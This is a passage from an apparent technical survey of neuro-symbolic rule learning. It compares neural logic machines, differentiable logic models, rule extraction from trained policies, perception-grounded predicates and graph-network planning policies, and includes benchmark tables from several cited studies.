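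| On | 0.885 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| Sorting, 10 numbers | 0.866 | 0.939 | 0.939 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| Sorting, 50 numbers | out of memory | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.559 | 0.559 |
| Path finding, 10 nodes | out of memory | 0.970 | 0.970 | failed | 0.970 |
| Path finding, 50 nodes | out of memory | 0.970 | 0.970 | failed | 0.970 |
| Blocks world, 10 blocks | out of memory | 0.888 | 0.904 | failed | 0.894 |
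| Blocks world, 50 blocks | out of memory | 0.153 | 0.159 | failed | 0.230 |

On the easier tasks, the readable policies match the NLM. For On, where one block has to go on top of another, the whole policy is a single rule:

```
Move(a, b) ← (OnGoal(a, b) or IsFloor(b)) and not On(a, b) and Top(a)
```

Zimmer and colleagues could not extract a working policy from a DLM trained on rewards for path finding and the blocks world. They attribute this to a conflict with the curriculum, because the policy is hard to change in the next lesson if the shares settle on single predicates early, but hard to turn into a rule if they stay mixed until the last lesson.

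One response is to train several DLMs in sequence, each taking the predicates of the earlier ones as extra inputs. With rewards alone, this raised the score on ten-node path finding only to 0.319. It worked when the DLMs instead learned to copy a good policy, which gave them a right answer for every move. The blocks world took four DLMs of eight layers each. Zimmer and colleagues always trained them on seven blocks, yet the extracted rules also solved problems with 50. Assuming a penalty of 0.01 per move, as in the 2019 experiments, the rules needed about 77 moves and the NLM about 85. So a readable policy can transfer better than the NLM, although this comparison covers only one task and the best run of each method.

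Baugh, Dickens and Russo also aim to train readable policies directly from rewards. After training, their neural DNF-MT translates into a logic program that can include probabilities. It trains with actor–critic methods, in which a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. Zimmer and colleagues designed a critic that made both NLMs and DLMs learn much faster on Unstack, Stack and On.

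### Rules without templates

A rule in *ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) can keep, negate or leave out each candidate condition. Leaving a condition out means replacing it with True, which doesn't affect an "and". With ten candidates, a rule has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible forms but only 30 weights. Unlike in a DLM unit, the length of the rule doesn't have to be fixed in advance, but the list of candidates does.

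ANDRE also replaces the product in the soft "and", which works badly when the inputs are uncertain. If ten conditions each have the value 0.9, their product is only 0.35. ANDRE takes a weighted average that strongly favours the smallest value:

$$\mathrm{AND}(B_1,\dots,B_m)=\sum_{j}\frac{e^{-\beta B_j}}{\sum_k e^{-\beta B_k}}\,B_j$$

Ten values of 0.9 now give 0.9. If one drops to 0.1 and β is 20, the result is about 0.1. A larger β brings the result closer to the true minimum but can make training unstable. Further penalties push the choices towards 0 or 1 and ensure that the variables in a rule connect properly. Sharifi and colleagues report that ANDRE still recovers correct rules when a moderate share of the labels is wrong, and does so much more reliably than earlier differentiable methods.

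### Extracting a program from a finished policy

Another approach learns rules from a network's decisions without changing the network. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) records which action a trained policy ranks highest in many situations. A search then builds an ordered list of rules that reproduces those actions, and a program writes the list in Prolog, a language that runs logical rules directly. Because the policy supplies the labels, rule search can be used on tasks where only rewards are available.

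In one experiment the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The policy trained on an 8 × 8 grid, and its rules amount to this:

```
1. If there is a path to the goal, follow it.
2. If facing the key, pick it up.
3. If facing the door, open it.
4. If there is a path to the key, follow it.
5. If there is a path to the door, follow it.
6. Otherwise, turn right.
```

Garrido-Merchán compared these rules with decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. Some of the trees had the same relational information as the rules, and others had the coordinates of the agent and the objects. CART and VIPER are two standard ways of building a tree. The scores are average returns over 15 runs, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters:

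| Policy | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 (training) | 16 × 16 | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 | 12,038 weights |
| Prolog rules | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 | 9 rules |
| Relational tree, CART | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 17 leaves |
| Relational tree, VIPER | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 14 leaves |
| Coordinate tree, CART | 0 | 0.612 | 0 | 359 leaves |
| Coordinate tree, VIPER | 0 | 0.505 | 0 | 387 leaves |

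The coordinate trees fail on other grids because a test such as "is the agent's column at least 5?" means something different when the grid changes size. But the relational trees transfer as well as the Prolog program does, so the advantage comes from the relations rather than from first-order rules. The original network transfers too, so extraction preserved this ability rather than creating it. Garrido-Merchán wrote by hand the predicate that finds the shortest path. An NLM would have to learn it, and with a fixed number of layers it could only find shortest paths up to a fixed length.

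Rules like these are poorly suited to tasks that depend on measurements. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, the extracted rules did worse than the trees in all 15 runs. If the right action depends on a weighted sum of d measurements, rules that compare one measurement at a time have to approximate a sloping boundary with small steps. With B thresholds per measurement, that takes on the order of Bᵈ⁻¹ rules. Four measurements with ten thresholds each would need about 1,000 rules, which is too many for a person to take in even if each rule is simple.

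### Checking an extracted rule

The basic check is to run the rule and the network on the same inputs and count how often they disagree. For policies, those inputs should include situations that the rule leads to, because one wrong move can take it to a situation the network never reaches. Repeating the comparison on larger problems also helps, since small errors in the shares may matter only there.

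Some disagreements are harmless, so the count needs a measure of their cost. Garrido-Merchán uses a known identity for this. Let J be a policy's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ per step. For a network N and rules R,

$$J(N)-J(R)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s\in D} d_N(s)\,A_R\big(s,a_N(s)\big).$$

D is the set of situations where the network and the rules give different actions, and d is the discounted share of time that the network spends in each. A is the gain from taking the network's action once and then following the rules. If the two actions are equally good, the difference adds nothing to the sum.

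In a small key-and-door world with 16,944 possible situations, Garrido-Merchán could calculate every term exactly. The rules differed from a well-trained network 5% of the time. For that much disagreement, a standard worst-case bound allows a loss of about 990, which is useless when the reward for reaching the goal is 1. The rules in fact did better than the network, by 0.073.

When the network had stopped training early, the first version of the rules was often poor. An automatic editor then added, removed or reordered rules and kept each change only if it increased the exact return. The edited rules reached the goal from every start and beat the network in all 15 runs. But they disagreed with the network's preferred action about 32% of the time, so they no longer explained why the network acts as it does. The unedited version is better for that purpose.

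Agreement with the network also doesn't show that the rule is right, and here reading it can reveal what testing misses. One of Zimmer and colleagues' published programs determines whether a person has a father. It has nine lines, and most of them are redundant. With F for "has a father" and M for "has a mother", they reduce to

$$\big((F\wedge M)\vee(F\vee M)\big)\wedge M = M.$$

In the learned rule, a person has a father exactly when they have a mother. DLMs scored 100% on this task, which means that everyone in the test families has either both parents recorded or neither. Testing on more random families of the same kind would never expose the mistake, but testing on a single family in which someone has a recorded mother and no recorded father would.

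## Getting predicates from images

So far, almost every network was given correct facts. The blocks-world policy received exact comparisons of coordinates, and LogiCity's drivers received the true value of every predicate. A camera supplies only pixels, so a perception module must first fill in the predicate tables. For IsAmbulance(x), it takes the part of the image that shows x and outputs a number between 0 and 1, while for IsClose(x, y) it needs information about both objects.

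One of the two ways to train the perception module and the NLM is to train them separately. People label the predicates, the perception module learns from those labels, and the NLM learns its rules independently. LogiCity has 11 properties and 6 relations, so an image with ten agents needs 11 × 10 + 6 × 90 = 650 labels. A simulator generates these automatically, but people have to label images from a street camera.

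In joint training, only the final answers have labels, which means ten actions for the same image. Gradients can pass through every step of an NLM, so an error in the answer can also correct the perception module. If v stands for the predicate values and φ for the perception module's weights, the gradient of the loss L is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \varphi}=\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i}\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial \varphi}.$$

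A predicate that had no effect on the answer gets no correction. If the rule contains "there exists", only the object with the largest value gets a correction.

### Handwritten digits on a graph

Dong and colleagues tried joint training in one small experiment in 2019. They adapted the task of finding nodes next to a red node by replacing the colours with images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, so that the task was to find nodes next to a zero. A small image network, LeNet, turned each image into ten numbers between 0 and 1, which the NLM used as properties of the node. The two networks trained together on 100,000 examples with 10 nodes each. They scored 99.4% on 1,000 test examples with 50 nodes each and new digit images.

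Guessing can't explain this score. If each node had three neighbours, for example, always answering "no" would score about 73%. But the task only requires telling zeros from other digits, so the ten outputs don't have to correspond to the ten digits. Dong and colleagues report only the accuracy of the final answers, which doesn't show what the outputs represent.

Imperfect perception also weakens one of the NLM's main advantages on larger problems. With exact inputs, the maximum over many false entries stays close to 0. With images, each extra neighbour is another digit that could be mistaken for a zero, and one mistake is enough to change the maximum. If the perception module mistakes 0.2% of images for a zero, a node with no zero among its neighbours gets a wrong answer 0.6% of the time when it has three neighbours and 9.5% of the time when it has 50.

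### Predicting actions from pictures of a city

*LogiCity* includes a harder image test called Visual Action Prediction, in which the network has to predict the right action for each agent from one picture of a city. To make the pictures varied, GPT-4 wrote descriptions of each kind of agent and place, an image generator drew about 2,000 icons from these descriptions, and a person selected 50 to 200 for each kind.

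The network's input includes each agent's position, size, direction and priority, so it doesn't have to find the agents. ResNet50, an image network, extracts features from the picture, and small MLPs predict each agent's properties from the features at its position. Other MLPs predict the relations from the positions, sizes, directions and priorities alone. An NLM with four layers and breadth 3, or a GNN, then predicts the actions.

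In easy mode the rules govern only Slow and Stop, and in hard mode they govern all four actions. The networks trained on about 8,900 images, either from one fixed set of agents or from 100 cities with random sets. All were tested on the same new sets of agents. Each entry gives plain accuracy and then weighted accuracy:

| Training | Agent sets | GNN, easy | NLM, easy | GNN, hard | NLM, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
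| Separate | Fixed | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.49 / 0.23 | 0.45 / 0.24 |
| Separate | Random | 0.51 / 0.54 | 0.60 / 0.56 | 0.48 / 0.28 | 0.41 / 0.36 |
| Joint | Fixed | 0.85 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.46 |
| Joint | Random | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.79 | 0.65 / 0.54 | 0.69 / 0.50 |

In hard mode with separate training, the NLM leads on weighted accuracy and the GNN on plain accuracy. With joint training on random agent sets, the NLM leads on plain accuracy and the GNN on weighted accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that the NLM excels in hard mode, but whether it does depends on which accuracy measure is used.

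### Why the two measures disagree

Plain accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. Weighted accuracy starts from the recall for each action, which is the share of cases requiring that action in which the network predicts it. It then gives rare actions more weight:

$$\text{weighted accuracy}=\frac{\sum_a \text{Recall}_a/N_a}{\sum_a 1/N_a}$$

N is the number of test cases that require action a. These are the hard-mode results for separate training on random agent sets, with the weights worked out from the formula:

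| Action | Cases | Share of cases | Weight | GNN recall | NLM recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4,155 | 29% | 11% | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Normal | 2,882 | 20% | 16% | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Fast | 715 | 5% | 65% | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Stop | 6,488 | 46% | 7% | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The GNN does better on three of the four actions. The NLM has a higher weighted accuracy only because Fast, the right action in 5% of cases, makes up 65% of the score. Always predicting Fast would give a weighted accuracy of 0.65, higher than any trained network achieves in hard mode, and always predicting Stop would give a plain accuracy of 0.46, higher than this NLM's 0.41.

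A simple average of the four recalls weights each action equally and is harder to exploit. On this measure, the GNN scores 0.40 and the NLM 0.37 here, but with joint training on random sets the NLM leads by 0.59 to 0.58. These differences are too small to show that either network is better at reasoning from images.

Whether varied training data helped also depends on the measure. Training on random agent sets raised weighted accuracy in all eight comparisons but lowered plain accuracy in six of them.

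The NLM has a clearer advantage in learning new rules. Li and colleagues trained an NLM and a GNN in easy mode, then gave them data from hard mode. With random agent sets, the NLM needed about half of the hard-mode data to match an NLM trained from scratch on all of it. The GNN didn't match a GNN trained from scratch, even with all the data.

### How errors multiply through a rule

Perception is a large part of the problem. These are the recalls for the eleven properties when the network learned them from labels:

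| Property | Recall | Property | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsCar | 0.98 | IsAtInter | 0.28 |
| IsPedestrian | 0.77 | IsAmbulance | 0.25 |
| IsYoung | 0.56 | IsReckless | 0.16 |
| IsBus | 0.40 | IsPolice | 0.07 |
| IsInInter | 0.33 | IsTiro | 0.02 |
| IsOld | 0.33 | | |

Li and colleagues report a weighted average of 55% for the properties, in which common ones such as IsCar count for more. The unweighted average is 38%. The weighted average for the relations is higher, at 89%, because the network can work them out from positions and priorities without the picture. The exception is CollidingClose, with a recall of 5%.

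One of the simulator's rules makes a bus stop for a pedestrian beside it:

```
Stop(x) ← IsBus(x) and not IsInInter(x) and not IsAtInter(x)
          and RightOf(y, x) and NextTo(y, x) and IsPedestrian(y)
```

Suppose the network gets the two negated conditions right. It still has to recognise the other four, and if its errors are independent, the chance of recognising them all is the product of their recalls:

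$$0.40\times 0.92\times 0.87\times 0.77\approx 0.25$$

So even a perfect copy of the rule would apply in only a quarter of the cases where it should. If each condition had a recall of 0.9, the rule would apply in 66% of them, and reaching 95% would require a recall of almost 0.99 for each condition. When the rule fails to apply, a bus may still stop because of another pedestrian or another rule.

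A missed condition can also trigger the wrong rule. Another rule in the full list makes a bus go fast if it has no reason to stop or slow down. In about 15% of cases, the network would recognise the bus but miss the pedestrian or one of the two relations. Unless another rule applied, the bus would then go fast beside the pedestrian.

Joint training avoids part of this problem because the rules and the perception module can adapt to each other. Under joint training, the NLM's recall for Stop in hard mode with random agent sets rose from 0.57 to 1.00. But nothing then requires each predicate to represent what its name describes.

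### Right answers from wrong predicates

A reasoning shortcut is a way of getting the right answers from wrong predicates. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The car's designers supply this rule, and the perception module learns only from "stop" and "go" labels.

A scene can contain only a pedestrian, only a red light, both, or neither. To get every label right, the module must output neither predicate when the scene contains neither. For each of the other three kinds of scene, it can output pedestrian, red light, or both, because all three lead to "stop". That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every label right, and only one of them gives the right predicates for every scene.

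For example, the module might report a red light whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light, and never report a pedestrian. No test on the same task would reveal the mistake. If the designers then added an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency when no pedestrians are on the road, the car would drive on towards a pedestrian that the module had labelled as a red light. The car's explanations would also be wrong, as would any formal proof that it always stops for pedestrians.

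One remedy is to use the same predicates in more tasks or constraints. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. In one of its examples, images show pairs of digits from 0 to 3 that must add up to 3. A module can satisfy this constraint by reading every digit d as 3 − d, and in total 16 ways of reading the four digits satisfy it. Adding pairs of a 0 and a 1, labelled with their sum, leaves two of these. Then adding a pair of zeros, labelled 0, leaves only the right one.

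Another remedy is to label a few examples of each predicate. In a task where the labels give only the sum of two digits, a network could classify every pair that adds up to 10 as 8 and 2. According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), one labelled image per digit is enough to resolve this ambiguity. The method compares new images with these labelled images, called prototypes. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) also uses prototypes to avoid shortcuts.

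The network's design can rule out some shortcuts. If one module processes both digits at once, it might swap them, which doesn't change the sum. A module that processes one image at a time can't do this. The 2019 digit experiment prevents such swaps because LeNet processes each node's image separately.

Another approach is to detect the ambiguity instead of removing it. Networks trained on the same answers may learn different shortcuts, so if they disagree about a predicate, some of them may have learned a shortcut for it. Marconato and colleagues conclude that preventing shortcuts without a lot of labelling is still an open problem.

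The problem is worse for an NLM because it also learns the rules. If the perception module learns the opposite of "zero", the NLM can learn a rule that negates that predicate and still give the right answers. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study learning predicates and rules together in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. They derive conditions under which both can be recovered, and find that existing methods often fail to meet them, even when several remedies are combined.

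### Rules and predicates written by hand

Recent systems differ in how much of the logic people write in advance. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAIL, which learns to play Atari games by copying a human player. The researchers wrote nearly all of the logic in advance: the predicates and rules for each game. GRAIL learns to recognise the predicates using labels from a program that extracts the objects from each frame. It also learns to predict where a person would look and to weight the rules.

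It uses the predicted gaze to reduce the influence of irrelevant facts. Each object gets a score s, which is the share of the gaze that falls on it. A predicate with value v that involves two objects becomes

$$v'=v\,\big(1-(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\big).$$

If Close(player, enemy) has the value 0.9, and the gaze shares are 0.5 for the player and 0.2 for the enemy, the new value is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The new value combines whether a fact is true with whether it matters. If the gaze predictor overlooks an enemy, the rules operate almost as if that enemy were absent.

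| Game | Neural network | Rules without gaze | GRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 306 | 2,519 | 6,308 |
| Seaquest | 139 | 454 | 502 |
| Freeway | 29.7 | 24.6 | 30.0 |

These are average scores over 50 test runs. Gaze clearly helped in Asterix. In Seaquest, the gain from gaze was smaller than the variation between runs and could be due to chance. The two rule-based systems beat the neural network by a wide margin in Asterix and Seaquest, but they started with handwritten rules for each game, so this doesn't show that they are better at learning rules.

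### Learning predicates from given rules

In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), experts also write the rules, but the system learns the predicates from labels that indicate only whether a scene satisfies each rule. Under one rule, it is unsafe for a robot to hold a sharp object close to a person. The researchers also supply background facts, such as which objects are sharp, and the names of the predicates. An existing object detector, Grounding DINO, finds the objects, and an MLP estimates the predicates.

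The system, NEUPRO, multiplies the values of a rule's conditions for "and". For "or", it uses a smooth version of the maximum:

$$\mathrm{OR}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\gamma\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{x_i/\gamma}$$

This approximation grows with the number of cases, unlike the true maximum. If γ is 0.05, twenty values of 0 give 0.15 instead of 0. The error matters little with a few objects on a table but could cause false alarms in crowded scenes.

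On seven safety tasks with images of a real robot, NEUPRO's accuracy was between 0.92 and 1.00. Separate image classifiers for each task, which used no rules, scored between 0.79 and 0.98. Ye and colleagues also checked the predicates, which is the right test for shortcuts, and found that they stayed accurate with new objects and in new tasks. But they used only five test images for each of the eight predicates, so they could easily have missed a shortcut that matters only in unusual scenes. NEUPRO also can't detect a danger that no rule covers or an object that Grounding DINO misses. Because it uses single images, it can't determine whether something is about to fall.

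### Inventing predicates for planning

When nobody supplies the predicates, a robot can judge possible ones by whether they help it plan. Suppose its planner has On and Clear but no predicate for whether the hand is free. It will produce plans that fail because they have the robot pick up a second block while still holding the first. Adding HandFree prevents these failures, which gives the robot a reason to invent it.

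*Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (Silver and colleagues, 2023) searches for a set of predicates that makes planning efficient on demonstrated tasks. People supply the robot's basic skills, a grammar for building new predicates, and the predicates that describe the goals. The inputs are measured object features, such as positions, rather than images. *VisualPredicator* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to images. Ye and colleagues describe it as learning the predicates and an abstract model of the world from the robot's own interactions. VisualPredicator gets its candidates from a vision-language model, so people can understand what the predicates mean from the start.

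### Learning without predicate or rule labels

Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026), in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, use no labels for predicates or rules. Their system, SLOT-DWN, solves visual puzzles such as deciding whether two shapes are the same. It works in four steps:

1. A network trained to reconstruct images divides each picture into objects and describes each one with a list of numbers.
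2. The program sorts the objects by position, from top to bottom and left to right.
3. It converts each number to bits by comparing it with several thresholds. With thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the number 0.6 becomes 1, 1, 0.
4. Small look-up tables compare matching bits of two objects, and further tables combine the results into an answer.

A table with two input bits has four entries, so it can represent all 16 functions of two conditions, including exclusive-or, which a single NLM unit can't represent. The first set of tables is the same for every pair of objects, so it can compare shapes that weren't in the training data.

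Eren and colleagues compared SLOT-DWN with OCRA, which uses a transformer for the reasoning. In the first four rows, training included only five of 100 shapes, and the tests used the other 95:

| Task | SLOT-DWN | OCRA |
|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 98.6% | 88.0% |
| Find the pair with the same relation | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| Complete a set of three | 84.4% | 86.4% |
| Continue a pattern | 91.5% | 92.8% |
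| Same or different, two shapes in training | 85.3% | 66.5% |
| Grid puzzle with one rule, new shapes | 83.8% | 87.5% |
| Grid puzzle with three rules, new shapes | 70.4% | 76.9% |

SLOT-DWN does best when there are very few training shapes and the rule is simple. On the grid puzzles, another transformer-based system, Slot-Abstractor, beat both, with scores of 92.3% and 78.3%.

People write no predicates or rules, but they choose the sorting order and which bits to compare. When Eren and colleagues replaced the matching of bits with random connections, accuracy at finding the pair with the same relation fell from 88.5% to 60.1%. Without sorting, it fell to 61.8%. Much of the ability to handle new shapes therefore comes from the design, as it does in an NLM.

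Unlike an NLM, SLOT-DWN shares its weights across objects only in the first set of tables. The later tables read the comparisons from fixed positions, so a trained network can't accept extra objects, and neither can an MLP with a flat input vector.

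## Choosing between a rule-learning network and other neural policies

An NLM differs from an unstructured neural policy in three ways. Its input is a set of true-or-false facts instead of pixels or raw measurements, it uses the same weights for every object, and it combines facts with operations modelled on logic, such as the maximum for "there exists". Any of these could explain why it transfers better. If the input explains the better transfer, a plain MLP with facts as input is enough. If the shared weights explain it, a GNN or an attention network should transfer as well. There is a reason to train an NLM in particular only if the logical operations matter.

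### What the comparisons isolate

Most published comparisons change several of these features at once. The memory network in the 2019 experiments read the same facts as the NLM but differed from it in the other two features. LogiCity comes closer to isolating them because it tested the switch from a map to predicates separately from the switch from an MLP to an NLM, but the second switch added shared weights and logical operations together.

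In their grandparent test, Luo and colleagues changed a single operation in the NLM. It transferred to larger families when that operation was a maximum, but not when it was a sum. But any graph network can use the maximum, and their GNN on pairs of people, which also used it, transferred just as well.

There is less evidence for the other logical operations. On the relation tasks, Zimmer and colleagues' explicit versions of "and" and "or" scored no higher than the NLM's weighted sums.

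### When better input is enough

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) retested the related claim that policies written as short programs generalise better than neural networks. They kept the networks plain and changed only what the networks observed or what the reward encouraged.

One test used Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and handles markers. The programs could only use local checks such as "is the cell ahead clear?", while a convolutional network in the original study saw the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a fully connected network the same local checks, plus the robot's own last action. (Without the last action, the robot can't tell whether it is going up a staircase or down.) The policies trained on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12. Each entry gives the average return there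 and then on a 100 × 100 grid, where 1 is perfect:

| Task | Programs | Convolutional network, whole grid | LSTM, local checks | Plain network, local checks and last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.13 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Top off markers | 0.81 / 0.21 | 0.32 / 0.01 | 0.63 / 0.15 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
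| Mark four corners | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 0.36 / 0.37 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Harvest markers | 0.45 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.00 | 0.32 / 0.02 | 0.59 / 0.04 |

The plain network transferred perfectly in four of the five tasks, with no logic and no weights shared over objects. The LSTM, a network with a memory that it carries from step to step, did much worse with the same local checks, so recurrence was no substitute for remembering one action. (The first three columns come from the original study, so some of the gap could reflect different tuning.)

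The plain network transfers because its input has the same length on every grid, and a strategy such as following the right-hand wall needs only the neighbouring cells. This approach works only when a few local facts determine the right action. In the blocks world, a block may have to move because of a misplaced block anywhere below it, and a fixed list of neighbours lacks that information unless a designer adds it.

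The second test was TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Earlier neural policies had crashed on every new track, while programs finished. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the networks simply drove too fast, so they changed one number, β, in the reward:

$$r=\beta V\cos\theta-|V\sin\theta|-V|d|$$

V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track, and d is its distance from the centre line. When the car points straight ahead, this reduces to V(β − |d|), so going faster increases it only while the car is within β of the centre. Reducing β from 1 to 0.5 halves that distance.

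With the lower β, 13 of 30 runs learned to complete the first training track, and 76% and 69% of those runs also completed its two test tracks. Only 4 of 15 runs learned to complete a harder training track, but all four also completed both test tracks. A network can therefore transfer here if the reward makes it drive cautiously. Caution may not explain why the programs transferred, though, because the program took 61 seconds per lap on the first training track, compared with 77 for the cautious networks, and still finished on every test track.

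Neither kind of policy was reliable at leaving a parking space. Neural policies succeeded in 86% of attempts with the gaps used in training and 18% with tighter ones. The success rate of programs in the form of small state machines fell from 26% to 16%. This was a smaller drop, but from a much lower start, and the neural policies still did slightly better in the tighter spaces.

Rajabpour and colleagues also propose a task meant to favour programs, in which an agent must find a way through a large maze with few walls. A recurrent network scored 0.09 on mazes of the size it was trained on, while a search over Python programs found breadth-first search, which works at any size. However, breadth-first search assumes the agent can jump between distant cells, so the program was solving an easier problem.

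### Simpler games that break trained policies

The altered Atari games of Blüml and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against unstructured policies. One alteration stops all the cars in Freeway, a game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. People did better in 13 of the 15 altered games in the human study and worse in two. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based networks, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15.

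Colour changes hardly affected agents that received symbolic input in the form of a list of objects. SCoBots, which apply decision trees to such lists, lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. But most gameplay changes still caused large drops in every object-based agent. This fits the Pong example, where the shortcut was itself a rule about objects.

All of these agents had trained for 200 million frames on one unchanging version of each game. The experiment therefore shows the danger of training without variation, but not whether the same networks would fail after training on many variations. It also doesn't explain why IMPALA did relatively well. Blüml and colleagues suggest the reason is how IMPALA collects data and updates its policy, but its network is also more complex than the others', and they didn't test these factors separately.

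### Graph networks for planning

A GNN with symbolic input has two of the NLM's three features. LogiCity's GNN was a weak example because it probably treated all relations alike. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, used a better one, with a separate small network for each predicate. In every round, each true fact q = p(o₁, …, oₘ) sends a message to each of its objects, and each object combines the messages it receives:

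$$m_{q,o_j}=\big[\mathrm{MLP}_p(h(o_1),\dots,h(o_m))\big]_j,\qquad h(o)\leftarrow \mathrm{MLP}_U\big(h(o),\ \mathrm{agg}_{q\ni o}\,m_{q,o}\big)$$

Here h(o) is a list of 64 numbers describing object o, and agg combines any number of messages into one. The network repeats this for 30 rounds with the same weights. Only true facts send messages, so the resources it needs grow with the number of true facts, whereas an NLM stores an entry for every possible fact.

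The policy compares the current state with each state that one action could produce, and assigns a probability to each of these next states instead of scoring actions directly. This comparison requires a model of what every action does, which Dong and colleagues' NLM policy did not need.

Training was also easier than in the 2019 blocks world. Ståhlberg and colleagues listed all the reachable states of small problems and began each training step from a random one, so the network often started close to the goal. Training on longer sequences of moves made the results worse. They trained two networks per domain and kept the one that did better on validation problems. These are the results for one of their two training methods:

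| Domain | Training problems | Test problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, one tower | 4–7 blocks | 8–17 blocks | 23 of 23 |
| Blocks, several towers | 4–7 blocks | up to 20 blocks | 26 of 26 |
| Gripper | 1–9 balls | 12–50 balls | 20 of 20 |
| Elevator | up to 8 floors, 5 passengers | up to 59 floors, 29 passengers | 30 of 30 |
| Visit all cells | up to 9 cells | 16–100 cells | 24 of 24 |
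| Delivery | smaller grids | up to 9 × 9, 4 packages | 24 of 24 |
| Collect rewards | grids up to 10 wide | grids 15–25 wide | 12 of 15 |
| Spanner | up to 4 nuts, 6 spanners | up to 12 nuts, 24 spanners | 15 of 22 |
| Grid with locked doors | smaller grids | up to 9 × 7, 5 keys | 11 of 14 |
| Logistics | fewer cities and packages | up to 4 cities, 6 packages | 8 of 22 |

In these tests the program stopped the policy from returning to any state it had already visited, which helps a poor policy eventually reach the goal by chance. With the other training method, the network solved 17 of the 22 Logistics problems, but in the 15 with a known shortest plan it took 77 times as many steps as that plan.

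### Why Logistics and Grid failed

Ståhlberg and colleagues trace the Logistics and Grid failures to two causes, neither specific to neural networks. One is the two-variable limit on ordinary GNNs. Because of this limit, the network in Logistics can't tell whether a truck carrying a package is already in the package's destination city.

For example, suppose two cities each have one truck carrying one package, and each city contains one package's destination. If each package is already in its destination city, the trucks can deliver both, and the links from package to truck to location to city to destination and back to the package form two separate rings of five. If the packages are in each other's destination cities, they have to be flown, and the same links form one ring of ten. If nothing else distinguishes the two cities, the GNN can't tell these arrangements apart, just as it can't tell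 a hexagon from two triangles.

The other cause is that reinforcement learning optimises for the shortest plan. Finding shortest plans in Logistics and Grid is NP-hard, so a compact policy that always finds them is unlikely to exist, although simple policies can reach the goal with some wasted steps. The same is true of the blocks world, but the GNN still solved every problem there with nearly optimal plans, so this obstacle does not always matter in practice.

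Ståhlberg and colleagues tested remedies for both causes. They added a predicate that records whether a package is in the right city, and Logistics success rose to 91%, with plans about 4.5 times the shortest length. They then rewarded the policy for reaching the goal without going in circles, rather than for reaching it quickly. Success rose to 100%, with plans 11% longer than the shortest. They expected the same remedies to work in Grid but had not yet achieved this, because their generator produced too many trivial or unsolvable problems.

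The other two failures had different causes. When collecting rewards, the agent was sometimes more than 30 steps from the nearest one, farther than 30 rounds of messages can reach. In Spanner, training included too few dead ends. When the policy was evaluated more exactly during training, it solved every test problem.

An NLM can fail for any of these reasons except the two-variable limit, which breadth 3 removes. Ståhlberg and colleagues did not test an NLM, so whether one would learn Logistics without the extra predicate is unclear.

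### The symbolic counterpart

*Learning General Policies From Examples* provides a useful check, because its learner uses explicit rules and no neural network. Each rule describes a change to look for. With n for the number of blocks above a target block, two rules are enough to clear it:

```
not Holding and n > 0  →  Holding, and n decreases
Holding                →  not Holding, and n stays the same
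```

The policy may take any action that produces the described change. No rule increases n, so the policy can't run forever. The learner accepts only sets of rules that pass a test of this kind, whereas a neural policy may loop forever.

The learner found policies in 20 of 34 domains. In 14 of these, it needed only one example plan and, in some cases, a few corrections. In Blocks, it trained on problems with 10 blocks and solved all 30 test problems, which had 20 to 45 blocks, though it occasionally needed a short search. Of the 14 policies tested on much larger problems, 13 solved all of them. The learner also solved all the larger problems in the reward-collecting domain, where the GNN had run out of rounds.

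Yet its two-variable features were not enough for some domains, including full Logistics, and it handled only Logistics versions with one truck or one package. So a symbolic learner and a neural one failed in the same domain for the same reason, which suggests that how many objects the policy considers together matters more here than whether it uses explicit logic.

### Attention over objects

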